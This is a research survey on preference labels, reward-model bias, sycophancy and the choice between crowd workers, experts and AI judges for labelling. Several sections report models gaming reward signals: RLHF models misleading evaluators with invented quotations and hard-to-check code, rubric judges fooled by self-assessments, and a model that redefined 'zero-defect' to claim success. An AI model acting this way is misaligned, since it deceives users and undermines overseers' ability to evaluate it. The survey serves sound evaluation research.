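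A preference for familiar wording may come from the labels themselves. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour text to which the original model assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. A reward model that fit the labels perfectly would keep that preference, and more data would not remove it.

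#### Agreement with the user

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the labels. The researchers used an AI judge to rate how strongly each response agreed with the user in three datasets. Anthropic's labels came from crowd workers, Chatbot Arena's from members of the public, and Community Alignment's from annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

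| Users' claims | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The variation between datasets also suggests that the choice of labelers and the instructions they receive matter a great deal.

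But a weak preference in the labels can have a strong effect after training. Excluding ties, the preferred response in Anthropic's data was the more agreeable one 59% of the time, a bigger lean than in the worked example. The responses also differed in other ways, so agreement alone may account for only part of this lean. The researchers did not train models on these labels, so they couldn't observe how the lean would affect a trained model.

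A reward model can also learn a bias from correct labels. If most users in the data are right, workers who correctly choose answers that agree with the user may train the model to favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues found a bias toward agreement in all five of their reward models. They used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the model, the wrong answer got the higher score 24% to 63% of the time. The test doesn't show whether the bias came from the workers' choices or from how the model generalised.

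Optimization can strengthen such a bias even when no human labels are involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges that followed AI-written criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 10 training steps, models trained to favour these values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than models trained to favour the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers picked 20 values likely to show the effect, and values picked at random gave mixed results.

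Some sycophancy arises after training. In the same paper, putting a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. Better preference labels might make a model less sensitive to such profiles, but a developer can also leave the profile out when the answer should correct a factual error.

### Remedies

#### Checking the comparisons that matter

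A developer can look for a shared preference before training. To check for sycophancy, it can collect pairs in which the user is wrong and one answer agrees with the user while the other corrects them. With about 400 such pairs, a 55% preference is two standard errors from 50%. Ordinary data may contain few of these pairs, so the developer may have to write questions to produce them. It should also look for pairs with very lopsided choices, because these affect the average score most.

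If the preference is there, the developer can have experts relabel those pairs or add new ones in which the flawed answer loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues added such pairs to counter preferences for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained. Results on a general test changed little.

#### Penalising the unwanted behaviour

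Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a false claim. In the 55% example, subtracting 0.20 cancels the gap, so the model keeps agreeing 30% of the time. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the result of RLHF as little as possible, but it doesn't reduce the sycophancy that was already there.

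The right penalty differs from question to question, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average penalty for practical use. With an average penalty, agreement could still rise on some questions if it fell on others. The method also needs a reliable way to detect false claims and agreement with them, and the chatbot may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. They did not test their penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

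Penalties that correct one problem can also cause others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause.

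Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers would not have caught this problem, because it appears only in the answers that the chatbot learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a side effect. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy together.

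Sycophancy is also harder to remove from a reward model than a preference for length. Fein and colleagues found directions in reward models' internal activity that corresponded to length and expressions of uncertainty. Removing these directions reduced those biases with few side effects. When they tried the same with agreement, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

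#### Scoring qualities separately

Separate labels for truth, tone and length let a developer give truth more weight than the others. Two qualities can be very different. In Anthropic's project, reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. But separate labels don't help if workers can't judge the quality in question, and workers asked only about accuracy may still miss the errors.

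Many developers now use rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge scores one by one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that the usual method, adding up the points, lets an answer make up for a serious failure by meeting other criteria. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for correcting a false claim and 2 points each for a friendly tone, clear structure and practical advice. A blunt correction earns 3 of the 9 points, while a friendly, well-organised answer with practical advice earns 6 even if it leaves the false claim uncorrected. One solution is to group criteria so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

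Models can also exploit rubrics that mostly reward answers for including things. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 90% of a rubric's weight was on such criteria. Training made answers more complete but less concise and less accurate. The AI judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models have also learned to fool the judge by adding long assessments of their own answers. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), gains on unfamiliar kinds of prompts rose at first and then declined as training continued.

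The strongest evidence for rubrics comes from Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in experiments. AI models scored and ranked answers, and the researchers estimated how much weight each criterion carried in the rankings. With Google's Gemma model, sycophancy had a positive weight, even though the principles discourage it. The researchers could see and change this weight, which would have been hidden in an ordinary reward model.

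The AI judge detected sycophancy by comparing each answer with answers to the same question without the user's opinion, which avoids treating all agreement as flattery. The researchers then penalised sycophancy and tested whether models rated the same text differently when the user claimed to like or dislike it. The difference in ratings shrank substantially in all three models tested, including on kinds of text left out of training, but it didn't disappear.

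In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to labels for job recommendations. Models trained with ordinary reward models largely reproduced the stereotypes, while models trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric recorded whether a model treated men and women differently but not which group benefited, so it could not directly reward the stereotype. It would protect less well against an error that it can express, such as a preference for thorough-looking answers.

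The experiments used AI labels and artificial biases, so they don't show how well a rubric would filter the errors of real crowd workers. Each model also learned from the best of a fixed set of answers, whereas in full RLHF a model keeps writing new answers and has more chances to produce one that scores well for the wrong reasons.

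## Labelling subtle model behaviour

Suppose a user shows a chatbot the budget for a new café, and the chatbot replies, "Your numbers look solid." A worker has to decide whether this is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If the numbers are solid, the reply is correct. If they aren't, the model may have flattered the user or made an honest mistake.

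Behaviour is subtle when reading one reply carefully isn't enough to label it. This can happen for several reasons:

- The evidence isn't in the text. To check the budget, the worker would need to know local rents and what similar cafés earn.
- The behaviour appears only across conversations. A chatbot that praises every budget is flattering people, but no single reply shows this.
- The label depends on what the model knew. Calling the reply deceptive implies that the model had reason to think the numbers were wrong.
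- The answer is persuasive. A page of confident, invented figures about café rents may convince a worker who would have doubted a single sentence.

### Persuasive wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people accept wrong answers from a model before and after RLHF. The evaluators didn't know which version had written each answer.

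In the reading task, evaluators saw a passage, a question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to search the passage or rely on the argument. The reference labels came from three to five people who had no time limit.

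In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. The reference label was "correct" only if the program passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

These evaluators were more carefully chosen than most crowd workers. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork and kept 35 after a training round. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students, all with Python experience. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts in both tasks.

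The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong overall and their false positive rate, which is how often they accepted a wrong answer on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' errors, before and after RLHF | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading; reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
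| Reading; reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, the false positive rate rose by 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming. Both figures are percentage points, from the first and last rows of the table. In relative terms, each rate rose by about 60%.

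RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In one reading experiment, evaluators did worse than chance. Taking a majority vote wouldn't have solved the problem, because it doesn't remove mistakes that most evaluators share.

The evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard after RLHF. On the reading tasks, they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). Depending on the experiment, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers.

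Their comments help explain why. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes defended one answer at first and then supported the other, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programming model wrote more tangled code after RLHF, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests instead of following the logic. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

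### Whether ordinary training produces such answers

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticise this training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the code cut the reading passages to about 480 tokens before passing them to the model, which by their estimate left 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the text. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

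Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the one experiment of the three that used general chatbot preferences. This time they gave the full passage to both the reward model and the language model, and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the language model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the passage.

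The programming experiment had a milder version of the same issue. Its code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer either.

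The dispute is mainly about how the persuasive answers arose. The evaluators had the passage in front of them, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. The original experiment is therefore still good evidence that people short of time accept persuasive wrong answers, but it does not reliably show how often ordinary RLHF produces them. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

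*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that ratings rose after RLHF while responses became more misleading. More than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating after training. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the trained model made more unverified claims and more statements that were technically true but misleading.

### Sycophancy that users don't notice

People may also fail to notice when a chatbot agrees with their own mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning fix two programs, each containing four planted errors. For one program, the students used a chatbot instructed to affirm their beliefs, even wrong ones, and for the other they used a chatbot without those instructions. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program.

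Students made about 49% of the possible improvement in a program's performance with the ordinary chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the students had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Only 7 of the 24 (29%) described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot agreeing more or offering fewer alternatives. Another 5 mentioned unrelated differences, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed none. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the 29% is wide, from about 15% to 49%.

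None of the factors that Bo and colleagues measured predicted who would notice. They tested students' knowledge of machine learning, their usual use of chatbots, and how much more they had learned, or felt they had achieved, with the less sycophantic chatbot. But only seven students noticed, so the analysis could have missed all but very strong effects, and it doesn't show that knowledge of machine learning is no help.

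Some students blamed themselves for the difference. One said the sycophantic chatbot had simply validated their ideas, but added that "it could have been the way I prompted".

These students were using the chatbots rather than labelling responses, and nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. The researchers also asked an outside expert in machine learning to compare the two chatbots' responses to questions that contained a misconception. The expert judged the sycophantic chatbot more validating 77% of the time and the other 3% of the time. Knowing what to look for, seeing the responses together and understanding the subject may all have helped the expert.

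However, the expert also judged the sycophantic chatbot more validating on 63% of questions that contained no misconception, so the expert was probably responding partly to its tone. A worker who relies on tone will flag warm replies that are correct and miss sycophantic ones that sound neutral.

Workers who judge replies to their own messages, as Anthropic's did, face the same difficulty. Asking them to watch for sycophancy won't help if they don't know they are wrong.

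### Written criteria

Researchers have labelled deception quite consistently when given written criteria for what evidence to look for. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on software tasks with two kinds of request.

Some requests were impossible to meet, such as proving from a few days of testing that a system had no defects. The researchers asked each model to write out its reasoning separately from its final answer. They labelled the response deceptive if the model recognised the problem but still presented the goal as achievable. If the model never recognised the problem, they labelled the response a hallucination or a failure of ability.

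Other requests openly asked for help deceiving someone, such as by writing a report claiming that a failed software release had succeeded. A response counted as deceptive if it gave real help, even with a warning. This label didn't depend on the model's reasoning.

Two researchers independently labelled 50 responses to impossible requests and 50 to openly deceptive requests. They initially agreed on 92% of the first set (confidence interval about 81% to 97%) and 90% of the second (about 79% to 96%), and a third researcher settled the disagreements. Models behaved deceptively in more than half of the benchmark's responses, so chance agreement was probably not much above 50%, and kappa was probably around 0.8.

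The criteria made the task easier because reviewers could compare texts instead of judging the model's intentions. In one case, a user pressed GPT-5.5 for proof that a system had no defects. The model redefined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no known defects serious enough to block release, then concluded that the system qualified. The resulting plan looked professional and was internally consistent, so a reviewer might accept it unless they compared it with the request and saw that the standard had changed.

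However, a model can detect a problem without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Two labellers following these criteria may then agree that the response shows a failure of ability when it does not.

Studies of sycophancy show that agreement between annotators depends heavily on what they are asked. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three annotators labelled 200 items and agreed very well on whether an answer was sycophantic, with a kappa of 0.87. When they classified how the model's reasoning had gone wrong, kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.35 to 0.46.

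In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators had to cite evidence for each part of their judgment. They agreed on the final label 86% of the time, with an alpha of 0.67. Alpha was 0.72 on whether the substance of the answer had become worse, but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue that the model could follow. The study covered just 48 conversations, so these differences are uncertain.

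Agreement can be lower even when the labellers designed the study. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), the five authors labelled whether each of 300 responses suggested that a user had done something wrong in a personal dispute. Three of them judged each response, and they agreed 75% of the time on average. A response can hint at criticism without stating it, so the right label isn't always obvious, even when the question is clear.

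Most of these labellers were researchers applying their own criteria, so the figures don't show how well crowd workers would do. No published study appears to compare crowd workers' and experts' labels for sycophancy or deception on the same responses. The closest evidence comes from the study of empathic communication, in which crowd workers often missed dismissive replies that experts recognised.

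### When the behaviour is rare

Even fairly accurate workers produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are sycophantic, and workers flag 70% of these but also wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 replies, they would flag 140 of the 200 sycophantic ones and 980 of the other 9,800. Only 12.5% of the 1,120 flags would be correct.

The table shows how voting changes the result if workers' errors are independent.

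| Who must flag a reply | Sycophantic replies flagged (of 200) | Innocent replies flagged (of 9,800) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 140 | 980 | 12.5% |
| At least two of three | 157 | 274 | 36% |
| At least three of five | 167 | 84 | 67% |
| All three of three | 69 | 10 | 87.5% |

Requiring all three workers to agree makes the flags much more reliable but misses about two-thirds of the sycophantic replies. That may be acceptable for collecting clear examples, but not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs.

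Voting helps less when workers share a misconception about what sycophancy looks like. Suppose 5% of innocent replies look sycophantic to everybody, perhaps because they agree warmly with a user who is right, while each worker still correctly labels 90% of innocent replies as innocent. Only about 22% of the replies flagged by a majority of three workers would then be sycophantic. A huge panel that caught every sycophantic reply would still wrongly flag that 5%, so only 29% of the replies it flagged would be sycophantic.

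A validation set with many positive cases can hide this problem. If half the replies in a test set were sycophantic, 87.5% of one worker's flags would be right, compared with 12.5% if only 2% were sycophantic, even with the same level of skill. A good result on a benchmark where half the responses are deceptive is therefore weak evidence that flags would be reliable in ordinary use.

Rarity also makes it hard to measure changes in sycophancy. If one worker labels each reply, 11.2% of replies are flagged when 2% are sycophantic, and 12.4% when 4% are. A developer would need nearly 6,000 labelled replies from each version of the chatbot to make this 1.2-point difference twice its standard error. With perfect labels, about 600 from each version would give the same level of precision relative to the difference.

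If the developer knows how often workers catch sycophancy and how often they raise false alarms, it can estimate the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.112 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 2%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 9%, the same flags would mean that 3.6% of replies were sycophantic, and if it were 11%, only 0.3%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 replies known not to be sycophantic.

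### What more workers, time or training can fix

Before paying for more labels, a developer can ask whether a worker with unlimited time could find the answer in the material provided. If so, changing the task may be enough to get accurate labels. Otherwise, additional workers will mostly repeat the same guess.

| Why the label is hard | What more labour can do | What other evidence could settle it |
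|---|---|---|
| Workers make random slips | More votes remove many of them | None needed |
| A persuasive answer hides an error that workers could check | More time and practice can help; more votes may not | The full source, or a thorough set of tests |
| The claim depends on facts outside the text | Search and training in the subject can help | A reliable source or known answer |
| The behaviour appears only across conversations | Workers can compare replies if they see them together | Replies to the same question with and without the user's opinion |
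| The label depends on what the model knew | Training helps only if there is relevant evidence to read | The model's reasoning, or its answer to the same question in a neutral setting |

In the reading task used by Wen and colleagues, three minutes wasn't enough for many evaluators. More time would probably have helped, because the passages contained the evidence they needed, and other people had produced the reference labels from the same passages without a time limit. More time wouldn't help the café worker, who can't learn anything about rents by rereading "Your numbers look solid".

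Labellers should not be told which model wrote a response, because the name could influence their ratings without helping them judge the text. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), annotators saw the user's message, the response and the scoring rules, but not the model's name.

### Planted cases with known answers

Developers can also create cases where they know in advance what a sycophantic model would do. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recalling Too Well* to test chatbots that keep notes about users from one conversation to the next.

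The researchers started with questions about science, medicine and morality that had reference answers. For each question, a language model wrote an earlier conversation in which the user voiced a misconception that pointed to a particular wrong answer. The researchers then asked the tested model the question, along with either that conversation or a memory system's notes on it. They counted how often the model switched to that wrong answer, using only questions it had answered correctly without the conversation.

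On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with notes from Mem0, a memory product. On science and medicine, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%. A worker who saw only the final reply would have seen a wrong answer but no sign that the user's earlier opinion had caused it.

When GPT-5.2 answered the questions again with no conversation or notes, it switched to the planted answer by chance about 1% of the time. The 1.1% switch rate for science with the full conversation is therefore no evidence of sycophancy, but the 41.2% rate is strong evidence that the notes changed the model's answers.

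Crowd workers in this study rated how realistic the conversations were, not whether the chatbot was sycophantic. The researchers recruited 24 people on Prolific, eight for each of three sets of 50 conversations, and four people rated each conversation. The table shows their ratings of overall realism.

| Conversations | Most raters found it at least partly realistic | At least one rater found it very realistic |
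|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 94% | 96% |
| Planted, science and medicine | 90% | 38% |
| Planted, moral questions | 76% | 82% |

The raters often disagreed about individual conversations, so Bensal and colleagues reported only totals for each set. Such ratings can show that a set looks artificial, but they are a poor basis for deciding which conversations to remove. If a developer plans to mix planted cases into workers' ordinary tasks, the low score for science matters because workers may recognise the planted cases and take more care with them.

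Planted cases are also useful only if their reference answers are right. In one moral question, a school bully demands lunch money, and the reference answer is to stand up to him. The planted "misconception" is that running away is safer. The source dataset had excluded norms that its contributors considered controversial, but many sensible people would still choose to run. A model that changes its answer after hearing the user's view has been influenced, but its new answer isn't necessarily less accurate.

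A developer can test how well workers detect sycophancy by giving them planted sycophantic replies mixed with non-sycophantic ones on the same subjects. If workers catch 70 of 100 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 60% to 78%. The non-sycophantic replies should include warm agreement with users who are right. Otherwise, workers could score well by flagging every friendly reply.

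Researchers can study behaviour that no single reply reveals by training a model to have a particular tendency. Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and hide that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so others can test their own methods on a model whose hidden objective is known.

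Success on planted cases may not carry over to behaviour that arises without being planted. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on incorrect programs from a model they had trained with RLHF. Although this detector was software, human workers might also catch fewer real cases than planted ones if the planted cases are more obvious.

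## Choosing between crowd workers, experts and AI judges

Crowd workers, expert annotators and AI judges make different mistakes and charge very different prices. A developer can choose between them in four steps:

1. Name the error that would do the most harm, such as random slips, a shared preference for long answers, or a lack of facts.
2. Test every kind of labeller on the same reference sample. Part of the sample should be random, and part should contain the suspected error, such as fluent answers with a false claim. Experts settle the reference labels first, using sources. Workers, other experts and the AI judge then label the items separately.
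3. Compare the costs, including training, checking and discarded work.
4. Give each kind of item to the cheapest labeller that does well enough on it.

The sample needs to be fairly large. Two hundred items are enough to distinguish a labeller with 75% accuracy from one with 90%, but not one with 80% from one with 84%.

### Comparing costs

AI labels are often far cheaper than crowd labels. For their TikTok comments, Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8 cents per label to Prolific workers and 0.1 cents per label for GPT-5.2. A more expensive model and a longer prompt can narrow the gap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36 per example, compared with £0.41 for three crowd labels.

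Experts cost much more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) values its lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where it recruited them, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for an oncologist.

Usable labels from crowd workers can cost more than the advertised price. Hartmann paid crowd workers $40.98 per 100 labels, but had to discard so many workers' labels that 100 usable ones cost $93.33. The local students cost $68.75 and were also more accurate.

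Dividing the price of a label by the worker's accuracy is also misleading. A worker who chooses between A and B by flipping a coin, at 10 cents a label, is right half the time, so each correct label costs 20 cents, but a model can't learn anything from these labels. If errors are random, a label's training value is roughly (2p − 1)², where p is its chance of being right. The table applies this formula to some invented prices.

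| Labeller | Right | Price per label | Value of a label | Cost of the same information as one perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | 75% | $0.50 | 0.25 | $2.00 |
| Expert | 90% | $1.00 | 0.64 | $1.56 |
| Expert | 90% | $5.00 | 0.64 | $7.81 |
| AI judge | 85% | $0.01 | 0.49 | $0.02 |

The expert is the better buy at less than $1.28 per label, which is 2.56 times the crowd worker's price. If the developer had to discard crowd labels at the rate Hartmann did, each usable crowd label would cost $1.14, and the expert would be the better buy at up to $2.92.

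### When the cost comparison fails

The calculation fails when workers share errors. Suppose they are right 75% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time on the one comparison in ten that pairs a fluent false answer with a plain true one. The formula still gives the labels on those comparisons a small positive value, (2 × 0.4 − 1)² = 0.04, because squaring removes the minus sign, but training on them pushes the reward model towards the false answer.

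For $1,000, the developer could buy 2,000 crowd labels on such comparisons. Of these, 60% would favour the false answer, with a confidence interval of about 58% to 62%, so the developer would be very sure of the wrong conclusion. Experts who were right 90% of the time would be a better buy here, even at $15 a label, 30 times the crowd price. The same money would buy only 66 of their labels, but those would clearly favour the true answer, with an interval of roughly 80% to 95%.

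The developer can still use crowd workers for the other nine-tenths of the data if it can identify the risky comparisons beforehand. For example, an AI model could flag answers that make factual claims.

Shared errors also reduce the value of extra votes on a single item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

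Here k is the number of labellers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone is wrong on the same items. Five workers with a ρ of 0.3 provide the equivalent of 2.3 independent votes. At $0.50 a label, each independent vote costs $1.10.

### The case for AI judges

AI judges can be more accurate than crowd workers, as well as cheaper. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge and crowd workers from Prolific check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI judge searched the web, judged each sentence up to 50 times and gave its most common verdict. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for a single worker and 80.6% for a majority vote of five or six workers.

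AI judges can also come close to the typical human preference. In Jin and colleagues' Chinese dataset, three PhD students agreed with one another on 78% of comparisons on average, but they agreed with six AI judges on 83%, probably because the judges made fewer random errors. Nakamura and colleagues found that when applying codebooks, language models usually matched the study's PhD students more closely than crowd workers did.

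AI judges' performance varies a lot between tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models' judgments with human labels from 20 datasets. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 when judging which response followed an instruction, but only 0.58 on a deliberately tricky version of that test. On medical safety, kappa was about zero for every model in the main results, partly because models often gave explanations instead of verdicts. The scores are out of date because the models are old, but the variation is a good reason to test a judge on the task it will do.

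### Why agreement between AI judges is not accuracy

Jin and colleagues' AI judges agreed with one another about 90% to 96% of the time. Some of that agreement may reflect shared errors, because other tests show that AI judges often make the same mistakes.

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

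Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on this and two similar datasets. But the comparison with models favours people, because the right answer was whatever most human labellers chose. Some of the model answers counted as errors may also have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Newer judges make fewer errors but share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from the RewardBench 2 test. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two judges that were each wrong on 8% of items would both be wrong on about 0.6% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

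Those accuracy figures may also be too high. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because AI models had supplied the reference labels for some categories. On 300 safety comparisons, the same three judges averaged 71%, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

Using AI judges from several companies is a weak safeguard against shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much as Gemini models did with one another. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier models roughly doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

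### Whose view an AI judge reproduces

An AI judge may agree more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues found that, for ratings on a scale, every model's ratings correlated more closely with those of non-experts. They suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, but call this speculative. The experts and non-experts also rated different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap.

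In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied expertise more directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored long AI-written reports on computer science questions, and five experts with a PhD or master's degree ranked the same reports. In the "near-expert" test, four of the experts ranked reports on existing questions in or near their field. In the "deep-expert" test, all five wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and ranked the reports that answered them.

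| Comparison with the AI judge | Near experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on which report was better overall | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Correlation between the overall rankings (tau-b) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Agreement on which report kept closer to the question | 43.3% | 54.7% |

The overall results suggest that the AI judge assesses a report like a well-informed outsider and misses some of what a specialist sees. Most of the experts took part in both tests, so the difference probably isn't due to their personalities. But the 8-point gap rests on just 60 and 75 pairwise judgments, and chance alone could produce it. The pattern also reversed on relevance, where the deep experts agreed with the AI judge more often.

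Hwang and colleagues also asked the experts to reconsider cases where they and the AI judge disagreed about relevance. Near experts switched to the AI's answer more often after seeing its reasons, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. Near experts who see an AI's verdict may therefore be poor at checking it.

Even experts found these reports hard to rank. In a larger test with randomly assigned questions, two experts agreed only 55.0% of the time, counting a tie as a separate answer. The AI judge agreed with them 51.6% of the time. The researchers recommend near experts for checking a judge that stands in for general users, and deep experts where the details matter. They report that an expert took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, at an average of $31 an hour, so each ranking cost about $24.

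### Using human labels to check an AI judge

A developer that relies on an AI judge still needs some human labels to find out where it fails. One method is to replace each human labeller with the AI in turn and see whether agreement within the group falls. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, did this with three sets of human labels on translations. Replacing a person with Gemini 2.5 Flash did not lower agreement on scores for translations from Chinese to English, but it did for translations from English to German. On minor errors, which matter most when comparing two good translations, all four models in the study agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

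But the whole group may be wrong, so the developer also needs the reference sample, with results for each kind of item. Hossain and colleagues also suggest using trusted labels to look for shared mistakes and to choose how to combine several judges' votes. In one of their tests, 100 human-labelled examples per dataset were enough to make that choice, and a plain majority vote did best every time.

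A developer that uses a cheap AI judge still needs trusted labels to correct the judge's bias statistically. Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, this correction can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. A developer testing its newest model will often have no judge more capable than that model.

### Sending hard items to people

Routing gives each item to a person or an AI, depending on which is likely to label it better. Jain and colleagues measured the AI's confidence by how many of its attempts gave the same verdict. They kept the AI's verdict when more than 62% agreed, and otherwise used the workers' majority.

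With a 62% cutoff, 280 of the 1,918 sentences (15%) went to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the workers' majority on 71.3%, so using the workers' labels for them raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. This gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers picked the cutoff using the same sentences.

Routing only the AI's uncertain verdicts to people leaves its confident errors uncorrected. Based on the published figures, the AI was wrong on about 111 of the sentences that went to people and about 125 of those that didn't, so more than half of its errors never reached a worker. To estimate how many confident verdicts are wrong, a developer also needs to have people check a random sample of them.

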